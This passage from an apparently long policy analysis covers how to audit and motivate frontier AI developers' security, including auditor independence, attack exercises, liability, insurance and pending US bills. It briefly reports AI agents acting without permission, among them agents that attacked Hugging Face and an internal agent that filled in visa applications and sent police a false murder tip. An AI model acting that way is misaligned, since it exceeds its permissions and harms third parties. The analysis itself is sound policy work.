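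Random assignment would be less random with six developers and three qualified auditors, especially after the regulator excluded auditors who had worked for a developer or owned its shares. But it would still stop developers from seeking out a lenient auditor.

If a regulator received six audits a year and rechecked each with a probability of 20%, there would be a 26% chance that it rechecked none that year, so it would do better to recheck a sample of the findings in every audit. A government team would be a better choice for this than the AI auditors themselves. If three auditors rechecked one another, each would have a reason to go easy on the others, since they might recheck its work next. The Gujarat engineers did not have this conflict because they came from colleges that never audited these factories themselves.

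Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy, because two experts can honestly disagree about whether a developer's protection against insiders is adequate, whereas an engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again. The regulator could instead plant harmless faults, such as an account that the developer should have closed, and base part of the auditors' pay on how many they find.

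### Certified websites with known flaws

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested the services that scan online shops for compliance with the card standard. They built a shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They bought or tried six commercial services and fixed only what each one demanded. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws.

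The best service left 7 of the 29 flaws in place and the others left between 15 and 25. Price was a poor guide to quality, since a service that cost $2,995 a year left 18 flaws and one that cost $250 left 15. (Two of the six, including the worst, weren't on the industry's approved list.)

Some of these flaws are hard to detect from outside, so a scanner that misses them isn't necessarily lenient. But all six services detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, an automatic failure under the industry's guidelines, and four certified the shop anyway. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanner may earn more because a strict one frustrates customers who keep failing, but they didn't test whether this explained the results.

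They also checked 1,203 real shops with a gentler tool and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. They assumed most of these shops had passed a scan, because banks require it. The 86% figure also overstates the danger, because the most common flaw, a missing check on code loaded from other websites, takes some effort to exploit.

The same data is weak evidence that certification works for the requirements scanners enforce. None of the six services would certify the test shop while it had a default database password or openly browsable folders, and none of the real shops had either flaw. But none of the services noticed that the test shop sent sensitive information without encryption, and 14% of the real shops also sent it unencrypted. Shops fixing what certification requires would produce this pattern, but so could better default settings in web software.

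The council that runs the card standard told the researchers that it keeps changing the tests it gives scanners so that they can't learn to pass them. It also warns or removes scanners after feedback from their customers. But a customer who wants an easy certificate has little reason to complain about a lenient scanner, so anyone who accredits AI auditors should test them directly.

### Overloaded agencies and narrow approvals

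Public inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect for business, but there may be too few of them. Mitch and colleagues report that the office that enforces American health privacy law was down to 60 investigators at one point. The law covers more than a million organisations, so if each visit took one investigator a week, visiting them all once would take about 320 years. The office instead relies on complaints, breach reports and occasional audits. In 2024 an official review found those audits too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

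Slow approval can also lead organisations to use systems that have not been checked. When the federal cloud programme FedRAMP struggled to keep up with applications, some agencies responded by using services it had not authorised. A developer waiting for an AI auditor might similarly keep using its model internally if audits were required only before release.

A regulator could set itself a deadline for each decision. But if approval were automatic once the deadline passed, applicants would gain from submitting long and confusing paperwork. A temporary approval with strict limits on use would be safer, because the applicant would still want the full decision.

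An approval can also cover the wrong part of a company. Federal agencies can use OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services that the government has approved. According to Mitch and colleagues, this lets the developers serve government customers without applying all the same controls to the environments where they build the models. A thief could steal the weights from those environments instead of from the approved cloud service.

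Some of this should be easier because there are few frontier developers. Sixty investigators with the right skills would be plenty for ten companies, and Mitch and colleagues note that a regulator could tailor its oversight to each developer. Finding qualified people and keeping developers from hiring them away would be harder.

### The January 2026 proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private audits under public oversight, much like audits of company accounts. Auditors would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

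Looking at the whole company helps because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. For example, a developer's main product may be well controlled while an internal tool has much broader permissions. A correct finding can also soon become outdated if the developer changes a filter or gives a model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

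The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They are separate from RAND's security levels, which describe how strong an attacker a system can stop.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors can see or do | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a model with its filters on or off, and read some internal information | Yes |
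| AAL-2 | Months or more | Also inspect parts of a model's internals, records of computing use and past incidents, and interview staff | Expected by the middle of the year |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Have full access to all models and examine any area of concern | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Understand all the company's systems, hardware and governance well enough to detect active deception | No |

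Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. But audits at these two levels are better at finding honest mistakes than fraud. A developer that deliberately hid a badly protected copy of its weights might well pass both.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them disclose financial ties to developers, standardise their contracts so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat results suggest that this work on payment deserves priority, because auditors there filed false reports despite limits on how long they could serve a client. The problem could be worse in AI, where an auditor might have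 only two or three possible clients and losing one could remove much of its income.

The waiting periods would also make good auditors scarcer, since many people who understand a frontier developer's systems have presumably worked for one. Auditors could pool specialists from several organisations, and an accreditation scheme could help train new ones. Brundage and colleagues want an official body to audit the auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation, because they warn that audits could otherwise turn into a checkbox exercise.

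Giving auditors deep access creates a security risk, because every auditor who can see sensitive material is another person for a spy to target. The proposal suggests showing some material to only part of the audit team, at the developer's offices, and having AI summarise anything too sensitive to share. But if the developer controlled the AI that wrote the summaries, the auditors would have to check that AI too.

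Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or certify products, so their employers could gain from more auditing. They acknowledge that audits are costly and achieve little without meaningful standards. A promise of "appropriate measures", for example, gives an auditor little to check.

### Audits of AI developers so far

Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist in December 2025, although a few early reviews came close. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at AAL-1. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its open-weight model gpt-oss, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is evidence that outside checks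 can work as intended.

Most of this work concerned how models behave, as did METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those reviews were informative, but they didn't test how well either company guards its weights.

Mitch and colleagues mention that some developers already use internal audits and outside penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems with its permission. But a developer that commissions such a test voluntarily can usually keep the result to itself, so customers and regulators can't tell a developer that passed a hard test from one that failed an easy one.

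### Attack exercises as a compliance test

An attack exercise is a penetration test that imitates a real attacker with a particular goal, such as stealing model weights. It suits an outcome-based rule because it tests whether the protections work together, not just whether each one exists. It can also find attacks that combine several weaknesses that each look minor on a checklist.

Mitch and colleagues outline a system in which some developers would face regular exercises, which the government would run for developers training models above 10^26 operations. Teams from the National Security Agency or the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could run them, as they already do for defence contractors without charge. The regulator would use the results to recommend improvements to a developer's security plan.

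A pass shows that one team did not reach its goal with the time and methods it was allowed. The table compares three developers, assuming that an attacker as skilled as the exercise team has the same chance of success every week.

| Attacker's chance of success each week | Developer passes a four-week exercise | Developer withstands two years of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 96% | 35% |
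| 0.1% | 99.6% | 90% |

All three developers would probably pass, even though the first would almost certainly lose its weights within two years. The third is only 1.2 times as likely to pass as the first, so a single pass barely helps tell them apart. A failure is much more informative, because the first is about 46 times as likely to fail as the third.

A developer might fare better against a real attack than the table suggests, because staff could notice the intruder during those two years and close the route. But a capable state may be more skilled than the exercise team, and it can do things the team can't, such as bribing or threatening employees and attacking suppliers that never agreed to take part. Passing one exercise is therefore weak evidence of protection at SL4 or SL5.

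The testing team can learn more by starting with an ordinary employee's access, as if the outer defences had already failed. It can also try to steal a harmless file as large as the weights, to avoid risking the real ones. The regulator should record how far the team got and how quickly staff noticed, since both can show differences between developers that all passed.

Once a good score is worth money, developers have several ways to get one without improving their security:

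- If they know the date, they can put extra staff on watch that week.
- If they set the scope, they can leave out the office network or an old copy of the weights.
- If they choose the team, they can hire one that rarely succeeds.
- If they can retake the exercise privately, they can report only the best result.

Retakes make a security test much easier to pass. A developer with a 40% chance of passing has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. A regulator can remove this advantage by registering every exercise before it starts and counting all the results. It should also choose the testing team and the scope, and change both from time to time so that developers don't just learn one team's habits.

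If nobody at the company knows about an unannounced exercise, staff may shut down a public service or call the police. A few senior people should know about it and have the authority to stop it, but the security staff on duty should not be told. The developer also needs time to fix what the testers find before anyone publishes the details. The regulator can still publish how long each repair took and send the testers back to check that the repairs worked.

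## Rewards, penalties and liability: designing the whole requirement

A regulator that can verify security still has to give developers a reason to provide it. It can make poor security more expensive or good security more profitable, but either approach can encourage conduct the regulator did not intend.

| Method | Conduct it rewards | Distortion it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Meeting the rule, or appearing to | Hiding failures and avoiding the trigger |
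| Strict liability | Preventing harm by any means | Withholding useful open models |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever earns a lower premium | Carelessness once the insurer bears the loss |
| Government contracts | Meeting the buyer's standard | Securing only what the government uses |
| Public help | Accepting tests, vetting and warnings | Cutting the company's own spending |

### Fines, publicity and contracts

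Most of the American security regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied rarely use their harshest penalties. A company that fails an inspection usually gets a repair plan, and tougher measures follow if it ignores the plan. The government regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI works the same way, with 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one.

A repair plan rewards developers for fixing what inspectors find, but not for fixing it beforehand. Suppose a control costs $10 million a year and inspectors have a 25% chance each year of noticing that it is missing. A developer that waits until they notice saves $40 million on average. The plan would work better if the developer also had to hand over what it had saved.

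Some regulators use publicity as a penalty. The US health department has a web page, often called the "wall of shame", that lists breaches of health records affecting more than 500 people. Publicity matters most when customers can punish the company by leaving. A developer whose weights were stolen might keep nearly all its customers, because its service would still work.

Access to government contracts gives developers a reason to spend on security only up to the value of those contracts. If meeting the standard costs $60 million a year and federal sales bring in $30 million of profit, the developer is better off giving up the sales. Mitch and colleagues describe small firms that avoid defence work for this reason. The government can keep more suppliers by lowering the standard, but then the contracts reward a lower level of security. An agency that can't do without a particular model also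 has trouble threatening to drop its developer.

### What public help can add

Government help works best when it provides something companies can't easily buy. For example, an intelligence agency may know which developer a foreign state is targeting, and background checks on staff can draw on government records. Mitch and colleagues recommend sharing more of this information with AI developers and giving them access to government penetration tests.

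The law can also make it easier for companies to warn one another. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft bill that would keep a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information in force until 2035. Companies could then exchange warnings without worrying about antitrust law.

Free services can replace spending that would have happened anyway. Suppose the government offers ten developers a free security test that costs $5 million per developer, and seven of them would have bought one themselves. The government pays $50 million for three extra tests, or almost $17 million each. It would get more for its money by offering the tests only to companies that can't afford them, or by testing things that private testers can't.

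Developers may also refuse a free test if the results go straight to the regulator. Keeping the testers separate from enforcement would encourage developers to take part, but the regulator might then never hear about a serious flaw. One compromise is to give the developer a fixed time to repair the flaw before the testers report it.

### Rewards and punishments in a technology race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishments in the same kind of race that Han and Lenaerts later used to study voluntary promises. Careful teams work at speed 1, while careless teams work faster but may lose everything in a disaster.

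If careless teams work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, a rule is needed only when the risk is between 33% and 78%. In that range, carelessness spreads even though both teams would do better by being careful. In Han and colleagues' model, careful teams can enforce the rule themselves. They can slow down a careless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up a careful one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

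In one case with a mathematical solution, punishment stops both teams completely. A careless team then gains nothing from racing a punisher and can profit only from races against other careless teams, so caution spreads whenever the risk is above 33%, which is exactly the range where caution is useful.

Punishment does harm when it is too effective and slows the punisher too little. Suppose it stops the careless team but slows the punisher by only a fifth. In the model, caution is then the better strategy at every level of risk, even 10%. At that risk, two careless teams would together earn 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 prizes in the time that two careful teams earn one. Punishment therefore loses about a quarter of the value by suppressing work that was worth its risk.

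Rewards avoid this because they make careful teams faster. If each team loses 0.2 in speed by helping and gains 0.7 from the other's help, both teams' speed rises from 1 to 1.5. They are then as fast as careless teams, without the risk of disaster.

But under the same payoffs, rewards must be very large to change which strategy spreads. When both careful teams have a speed of 1.5, caution spreads above a risk of 67%, instead of 78%. Lowering that threshold to 33% with rewards alone would require tripling the careful teams' original speed, because a careless team still wins when it meets a careful one. A team that accepts help and gives none also beats its helper, so rivals may be reluctant to offer any. A government could provide the help instead, since it isn't competing in the race.

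For AI, a reward of this kind could be a faster decision on a new AI model for developers with good audit records. It would work only if the audits were accurate, because the theoretical model assumes that teams always see whether a rival was careful. Like the later version, this untested model leaves out harm to the public. Including that harm would make punishment worthwhile at much lower risks and make the benefit of extra speed less clear.

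### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the animal hurts someone, however careful the owner was. The idea gained support in October 2026 as more cases emerged of AI agents acting without permission.

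The main argument for liability is that it makes the developer pay for the harm it causes others. In the earlier example of testing for a flaw, a developer paid 7 on average to test, disclose and fix, but only 4 if it didn't test, because it would pay just 200 if the flaw caused harm, while the public would lose 1,000. If the developer had to pay the full 1,000, it would pay 20 on average if it didn't test and 21 if it tested and hid the flaw, so it would test and fix the flaw instead.

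Under strict liability, a victim also doesn't have to prove that the company foresaw the danger, so a frank internal warning is less damaging in court than it would be in a negligence case, though it could still lead to punitive damages. Nobody has to decide in advance which controls a developer should install, which is useful when the technology changes faster than the rules.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, has drafted a strict liability bill for states to adopt. Individuals and groups could sue frontier developers, and the state attorney general could seek civil penalties. Developers couldn't force victims into private arbitration, and victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury. The bill would also cancel contracts that make someone else cover a frontier developer's liability.

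The last provision responds to developers' routine use of contracts to pass liability to their business customers. In a separate product liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) explains that developers do this even though they control the training data, test results and safeguards that determine whether a model is safe.

### Where strict liability falls short

A developer pays only if victims can trace the harm to its model. In the example, if victims recover less than 35% of their losses, staying ignorant again costs the developer less than 7, so it stops testing. This is a serious problem with stolen weights, because a criminal might use them years after the theft and the victim might never learn which model was involved.

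The developer must also have enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a disaster would cause $100 billion in harm, has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and would bankrupt a developer worth $20 billion. Preventing it is worth $100 million a year to society but only $20 million a year to the developer. A precaution that prevents it for $50 million a year is worthwhile for society, but the developer won't pay for it.

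Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A company that publishes a model's weights can't monitor the people who use them or withdraw a copy that someone has altered, but it might have to pay for harm those users cause. Fear of liability would stop some dangerous releases, but it could also stop good ones, because the developer pays for the harm without receiving most of the benefits. For example, if a release would earn its developer $10 million, give other people $50 million in benefits and cause $20 million in expected harm, society would gain $40 million. The developer would lose $10 million, so it would keep the model private.

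If American courts can't collect from a company abroad, liability discourages domestic open models while users download foreign ones. A law limited to frontier developers would spare most small publishers, but it would still discourage large companies from publishing strong models.

Kahn also warns that liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. Suppose a developer is liable for whatever a hospital software company does with its model and can't pass any of the cost on. The developer might prefer to make the hospital software itself, so that it can control how the model is used and keep all the revenue.

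Strict liability suits harms that are easy to trace and small enough for the developer to pay for, such as a break-in by its own agents during a test. It gives developers much less incentive to protect model weights from theft, so a direct security duty is still necessary.

### When insurance would improve security

Compulsory insurance could cover damages that developers can't afford to pay. But it can also create moral hazard, where developers take less care because the insurer will cover the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

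Suppose an attack has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion in harm, for which the developer is liable. An upgrade that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance.

| The developer's position | What the upgrade saves it each year | Does it buy the upgrade? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with $5 billion to lose | $25 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, with $1 billion to lose | $5 million | No |
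| Fully insured at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Fully insured, with a discount that reflects the lower risk | $25 million | Yes |

Insurance helps in this example if the developer couldn't have paid for the harm and the insurer charges less for better security. A flat premium makes a wealthy developer less careful than it would be without insurance.

Insurers can also inspect a company, refuse to cover it, or make it pay the first part of any loss. But Trout notes that they have sometimes underpriced coverage to win customers, and have encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information. Competition makes this worse, because a strict insurer can lose business to a lenient one.

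Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate for AI. It would cover catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. It would encourage a few major developers to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. It would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because the loss would stay with that company. Trout finds that the mandate works best with no-fault liability, under which the insurer doesn't have to guess whether a court will rule that the developer was careless.

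Limiting an insurance requirement to catastrophes makes sense because customers already punish many routine product failures. Catastrophes are rare, easy for confident founders to dismiss and too expensive for one company to pay for. Their rarity also makes them hard for insurers to price. A mutual insurer owned by the developers would give them a reason to watch one another, because one member's disaster would raise everyone's costs. But members might also use high premiums to keep out a new competitor.

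Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company did not fund the research. The conclusions about frontier AI are predictions based on economic theory and other industries.

### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues, writing for RAND, compare four ways of organising these incentives.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
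| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are informed judgments about systems that don't exist yet. A government mandate gets the highest rating for security because it can cover every high-risk developer and require protection against foreign states. It can still perform badly if nobody checks compliance. In the early years of its privacy rules, the US health department relied mainly on companies' own assessments. When it began auditing a sample of companies, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.

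Industry-led certification draws on developers' knowledge of which controls are practical, but developers can keep the standard easy so that companies will join. A federal review found that the industry-drafted security standards for the electric grid left out some recognised best practices. The body running a scheme also has to be willing to publicise failures, even though this could drive members away.

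These approaches can be combined, as they are for the electric grid, where an industry body drafts the standards and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. An AI regulator could similarly set the level of protection, let engineers from several developers propose controls that achieve it, and decide whether those controls are good enough. Public help with testing would reduce the burden on the smallest companies the mandate covers.

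### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three substantial proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress on 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The oldest of these proposals is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with current Republican support, is still a discussion draft.

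OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, proposes that governments require developers, inference providers, companies that deploy models and even users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for public investment in cybersecurity and for giving defenders advanced AI, which OpenAI sells.

| Proposal | Main pressure on the developer | Unwanted response it could encourage |
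|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent verification, but no binding federal safety standards | Modest promises that are easy to verify |
| MONITOR | Approval before release, with independent verification | Keeping strong models inside the company |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the company, binding standards and liability | Understating capabilities, or rushing work before the duties begin |
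| OpenAI's blueprint | Security duties along the whole supply chain | Disputes over which company controlled the system that failed |

The third column is a prediction, since nobody has had to comply with these proposals. MONITOR's licence gives a developer a strong reason to satisfy its evaluators if it wants to sell a model, but less reason if it mainly wants to use the model for research. SAFE AI addresses this by also testing models before internal use. Government evaluators also don't depend on the developer for their next contract, although they may want to work for it later.

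SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give developers a reason to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack. It would probably give them less reason to protect model weights, because a thief who uses a stolen model for an attack intends the result.

The draft also lets the Commerce Department's AI centre require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Developers would have a reason to set the limits high if they chose them themselves, and to run weak tests if the limits were strict. The regulator would therefore need to run the tests itself.

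Most of SAFE AI's measures would take 18 months to start, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. If AI is advancing twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the old pace. The delay would also give developers time to finish their riskiest training before the standards applied. Registration and incident reporting need less preparation than a full testing system and could start much sooner.

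Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

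Both provisions create poor incentives. If officials need clear evidence of an imminent disaster, a developer benefits when its tests are ambiguous. An evaluator who is paid in full for a critical report can still lose the next contract because of it. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic responded to the criticism by saying it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

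Senate negotiators were working on another version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care, requiring AI companies to take reasonable precautions, and would override state AI laws. That month, the campaign group ARI (2026) and its allies urged senators to keep state laws and let the government, not companies, set binding standards.

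The White House may act sooner than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The deadline rewards having an auditor by that date, which could lead developers to choose whoever is available.

### Rewriting one rule

Every clause of the following rule could be improved. The rule is invented, but its parts resemble real ones: "A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must, when it releases the model, certify that it has the listed controls and report any incidents it knows about." The penalty for breaking it is $1 million.

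| Clause | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of a model above 10^26 operations | Register training runs above 10^25; protect weights once training passes 10^26; meet the other duties before internal use beyond testing |
| Standard | Listed controls | A short list of basics, plus a goal: no criminal group or single employee can take a full copy of the weights |
| Verification | The developer certifies itself | The regulator assigns and pays an auditor, and runs a surprise attack exercise every year |
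| Reporting | Known incidents, at release | Search records every month; report serious incidents and warn victims within 72 hours; count the rest every quarter |
| Penalty | $1 million | Repay any savings, plus $5 million for an admitted failure or $200 million for a hidden one; insure against catastrophic harm |
| Review date | None | Review the list every year and the whole rule after three years |

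The new trigger removes the reward for keeping a model internal, and the lower registration threshold reduces the benefit of stopping just short of 10^26. The regulator could also add a smaller model if tests showed a dangerous capability. Publishing the weights wouldn't end the duties unless the regulator agreed that free copies were acceptably safe. The change would add paperwork for training runs that fail, and it would create a list of unreleased models that would be a target for spies. To see whether the change works, the regulator could compare registrations with data centre records and look for an unusual number of training runs just below each threshold.

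A standard can combine a security goal with a list of basic controls. The goal gives developers a reason to protect routes of attack that aren't on the list, while the controls deal with simple failures that some companies neglect. Developers could replace a listed control with another that works as well, as the payment card standard already allows. Someone then has to judge whether the replacement is good enough, which takes time and leads to arguments. Attack exercises are the best way to measure the standard's effect. If testers find the listed routes harder to use each year but the unlisted ones easier, the list is still displacing other security work.

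Auditors have less incentive to please the developers they audit if the regulator assigns them. If each developer needs one $2 million audit and one $1 million exercise a year, covering ten developers would cost $30 million a year, which the regulator could collect in fees. The security risk of giving more people access to sensitive systems may be a bigger drawback than the expense. The regulator could measure auditors' accuracy by the share of planted faults they find and by how often rechecks confirm their findings.

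Because the old reporting rule covers only "known" incidents, it rewards developers for not looking for them. In October 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic disclosed that an internal agent had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. The company told the governments involved months after the events, apparently because it had only recently found them in its logs. A duty to report known incidents would not have started until the company found them. The White House responded by ordering AI companies to disclose known incidents, which has the same weakness.

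A monthly search adds staff costs. It also creates records that plaintiffs may want, so the full reports should stay confidential once the developer has warned the victims. The number of reports is a poor measure of success, because a better search finds more incidents. More useful measures would be the time between an incident and its discovery, and how often the developer notices an incident before an outsider does.

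Suppose a developer could gain $40 million by skipping a control, and auditors have a 25% chance of finding out. If the developer hid the failure and was caught, it would repay the $40 million and pay the $200 million fine, so hiding it would cost 0.25 × $240 million = $60 million on average. If it skipped the control and then admitted it, it would repay the $40 million and pay another $5 million, or $45 million in total. Both are more than the $40 million gain, so the developer does best by installing the control. A developer that tried to comply but failed has no savings to repay, so it would pay only $5 million if it came forward, and would otherwise risk the $200 million fine.

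Under the old rule, hiding the failure would cost the developer $250,000 on average. The new penalties require officials who can estimate what a developer saved, and larger fines will bring more lawsuits. The regulator could track the share of auditor-found violations that the developer had already reported. It should also check whether insurance premiums vary with security, because if every developer pays the same rate, developers gain nothing on their premiums by taking more care.

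**Review date.** Yearly reviews keep developers from spending money on controls that no longer stop attackers, but they also make planning harder and give companies a regular chance to lobby for weaker rules. The old version should stay in force until a new one replaces it, because opponents could otherwise end the rule by delaying the review. The regulator could track how many attacks used a route that the required controls didn't cover, and how long each gap took to close.

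The regulator should start collecting these measurements at least six months before the penalties begin. Without earlier figures, reviewers couldn't tell at the three-year review whether security had improved. Ten developers are too few for reliable statistics, so reviewers would also need to look at individual decisions, such as why a company delayed a release or dropped a control.
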